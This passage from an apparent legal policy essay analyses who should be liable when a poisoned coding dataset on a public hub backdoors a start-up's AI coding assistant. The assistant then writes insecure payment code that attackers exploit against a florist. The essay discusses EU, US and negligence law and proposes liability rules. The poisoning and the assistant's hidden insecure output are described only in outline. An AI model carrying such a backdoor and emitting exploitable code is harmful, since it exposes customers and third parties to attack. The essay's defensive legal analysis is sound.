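The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected hardware. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). But since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with the first report due within 24 hours. The start-up would arguably have to report the backdoor as soon as it learned of the attack on the florist.

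An ordinary text dataset falls outside the Act because it isn't software. A coding dataset is less clear-cut, because the draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) counts source code as software even before it is compiled into a working program. But the uploader shared the rows for free, and the draft doesn't treat sharing free code on a public repository as placing it on the market. The final guidance, from July 2026, isn't binding.

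The hub has an even clearer exemption. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself count as supplying it, unless the host supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A hub that sells paid accounts might have to argue about whether its hosting is commercial.

This Act covers the start-up's assistant because customers install a program that depends on the start-up's servers. It probably wouldn't cover an assistant available only as a website, although that assistant would still be a product under the liability directive. From December 2027, the start-up will have to take due care with components from other people, for example by checking public databases of known flaws or running extra security tests. If the start-up breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, a court will presume that the assistant was defective.

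Manufacturers that find a flaw in someone else's component should also tell whoever maintains it. The maintainer of a poisoned dataset may be the attacker, so the start-up should tell the hub as well.

### Section 230 in the United States

If the florist lived in Ohio and sued an American hub, the researcher's report would matter much less. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a man told AOL about false and damaging messages posted in his name, and AOL was slow to remove them. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even after he had complained. Most courts have followed that ruling, and a hub that ignored the researcher would rely on it.

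The immunity has limits that could matter to a hub:

- It doesn't cover a site's own promises. In Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies (2024), an appeals court let users sue an app that had promised to unmask and ban bullies and allegedly hadn't. A "security reviewed" badge on the coding dataset could create the same problem.
- It may not cover a failure to warn. In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), the same court allowed a claim that a modelling website knew two men were using it to find victims and didn't warn users. There, the danger wasn't in anything posted on the site, whereas the hub's danger is in the dataset itself. The court rejected a failure-to-warn claim against the dating app Grindr in 2025.
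- It may not cover recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a different appeals court treated TikTok's recommendation of a deadly "challenge" to a ten-year-old as TikTok's own speech. Other courts disagree, so a hub's "trending" list might be risky in some states and safe in others.
- It may not cover a bad reporting tool. In 2025, an appeals court allowed a claim that Twitter's design made it too hard to report child sexual abuse material. A hub whose form sends security reports to a public page should take note.

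None of these cases involved training data. The failure-to-warn argument suits the florist's case best, because a hub can warn downloaders without deleting or editing anything, but it is still unlikely to succeed.

Congress may change the law. In December 2025, Senators Durbin and Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Durbin and Senator Hawley had already proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

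### Negligence and product claims

Even without Section 230, the florist would have to show that the hub had a duty to protect her. American courts rarely make a business protect strangers from someone else's crime. Many also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which make up most of hers. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms hadn't aided a terrorist group's attack merely by hosting its posts and knowing in general that it used their services. The florist would have a stronger case if the hub had ignored a report about a specific dataset, but ignoring a report is still not the same as helping the attacker.

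A product-liability claim against the hub would probably fail too. Courts have disagreed over whether Amazon is liable for other sellers' goods. A California appeals court held it liable for an exploding laptop battery in 2020, largely because Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. A hub stores and delivers datasets but does not sell them.

The closest precedent may be Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), in which two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what was safe to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A hosting platform could make the same argument about a million datasets it didn't write. But the court suggested that software might count as a product, and a dataset lies somewhere between a book and a program.

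The start-up is more exposed. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design. That was an early ruling and doesn't bind other courts. The start-up might claim immunity under Section 230, but its own model wrote the insecure code, and courts haven't settled whether the law covers such output. Its best protection may be its contract, because American courts often enforce limits on liability between businesses.

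### The uploader's crime

The uploader has almost no legal defence. Breaking into the shop's computers is a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Section 230 doesn't protect people from liability for their own uploads.

It would be harder to convict someone who planted the backdoor but never used it. The Act punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without permission. The word "information" seems broad enough to cover a dataset. But the damage would come only after a start-up had trained a model, a customer had used its code and someone else had attacked the shop. No court has decided whether the Act applies when the damage depends on so many later steps by other people.

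Victims can sue under the same Act, but they usually need to have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The Act doesn't allow claims for negligent software design, so it wouldn't help against the start-up. The uploader may be anonymous, live in another country and have no money to collect, so the florist's lawyers would try to recover the losses from the start-up and the hub.

### Four ways to divide the blame

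Full immunity for hubs, roughly the American position, lets them accept uploads that a cautious lawyer would reject. But it also lets a hub ignore a precise warning without being liable for the harm that follows, which leaves the victim to bear the loss. Defenders of immunity can answer that compensation needn't come from the hub. The EU directive, for instance, lets countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover damages from anyone liable. Such a scheme might compensate the victim, but it wouldn't give the hub any reason to read warnings.

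Liability after notice may give hubs too strong a reason to remove reported datasets. Suppose that one report in ten is correct and that ignoring a correct one costs the hub €40,000. Leaving a reported dataset up then has an expected cost of €4,000, while removing a free dataset costs the hub almost nothing. A hub that cared only about money would remove every reported dataset. Rivals and governments would soon learn that they could get a dataset removed by reporting it.

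Checking a report should be cheaper for a hub than complying with it. If a report has to include enough detail to repeat the training, the hub can suspend the dataset, run the test for a few dollars, and restore the dataset within days if it passes. The law should protect a hub that does this in good faith from liability, whatever the test shows. This approach can't help anyone whose loss comes before the first report.

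A duty of reasonable care would apply earlier. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a famous test for negligence in 1947: a person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. At the $126,000 estimated earlier for test-training on the 15,000 most popular datasets, preventing four losses like the florist's would more than cover the cost.

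Small hubs have good reason to fear such a duty, since a court could decide years later that they should have done more. They would have to do less under the formula, though. A hub with 500 little-used datasets could run the same tests for about $4,200, but if one dataset in 10,000 is poisoned, the hub would have only a 5% chance of hosting a poisoned dataset, and few people would download it. A published list of sufficient precautions would further reduce the uncertainty about what a court would require.

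More seriously, the tests would probably miss this backdoor, because the hub's questions wouldn't mention the payment tool. In Europe, a duty to look for poisoned data in every upload would also conflict with the ban on general monitoring. Gorwa and Veale foresee a "head-on collision" with the hosting rules if lawmakers treat hubs as distributors under product-safety law. Reasonable care is a sensible standard for things a hub controls, such as its own security and the handling of reports, but a poor one for predicting hidden effects.

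The facts best support holding the trainer, here the start-up, liable. It chose the dataset, had the finished model and earned money from it. It could have tested the assistant by asking it to build shops with the common payment tools, then running an ordinary security checker on the code. A hub could run this test for one dataset, but it wouldn't know which products people planned to build.

Such a rule could still bankrupt a small start-up over a trigger it had no realistic way to find, leaving it unable to compensate anyone. Compulsory insurance would solve much of this problem. Insurers would probably also encourage precautions by charging less to trainers who keep a list of their datasets and test their models.

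The best approach is to make the trainer liable first, without proof of fault, and the hub liable only if it ignores a well-supported report. After such a report, the hub should also have to warn past downloaders, which the Digital Services Act doesn't currently require. In Europe, the florist would still be left with a €40,000 loss, because the product liability rules exclude business losses. Extending those rules to cover the business losses of sole traders and very small firms would help people like her far more than suing hubs would.
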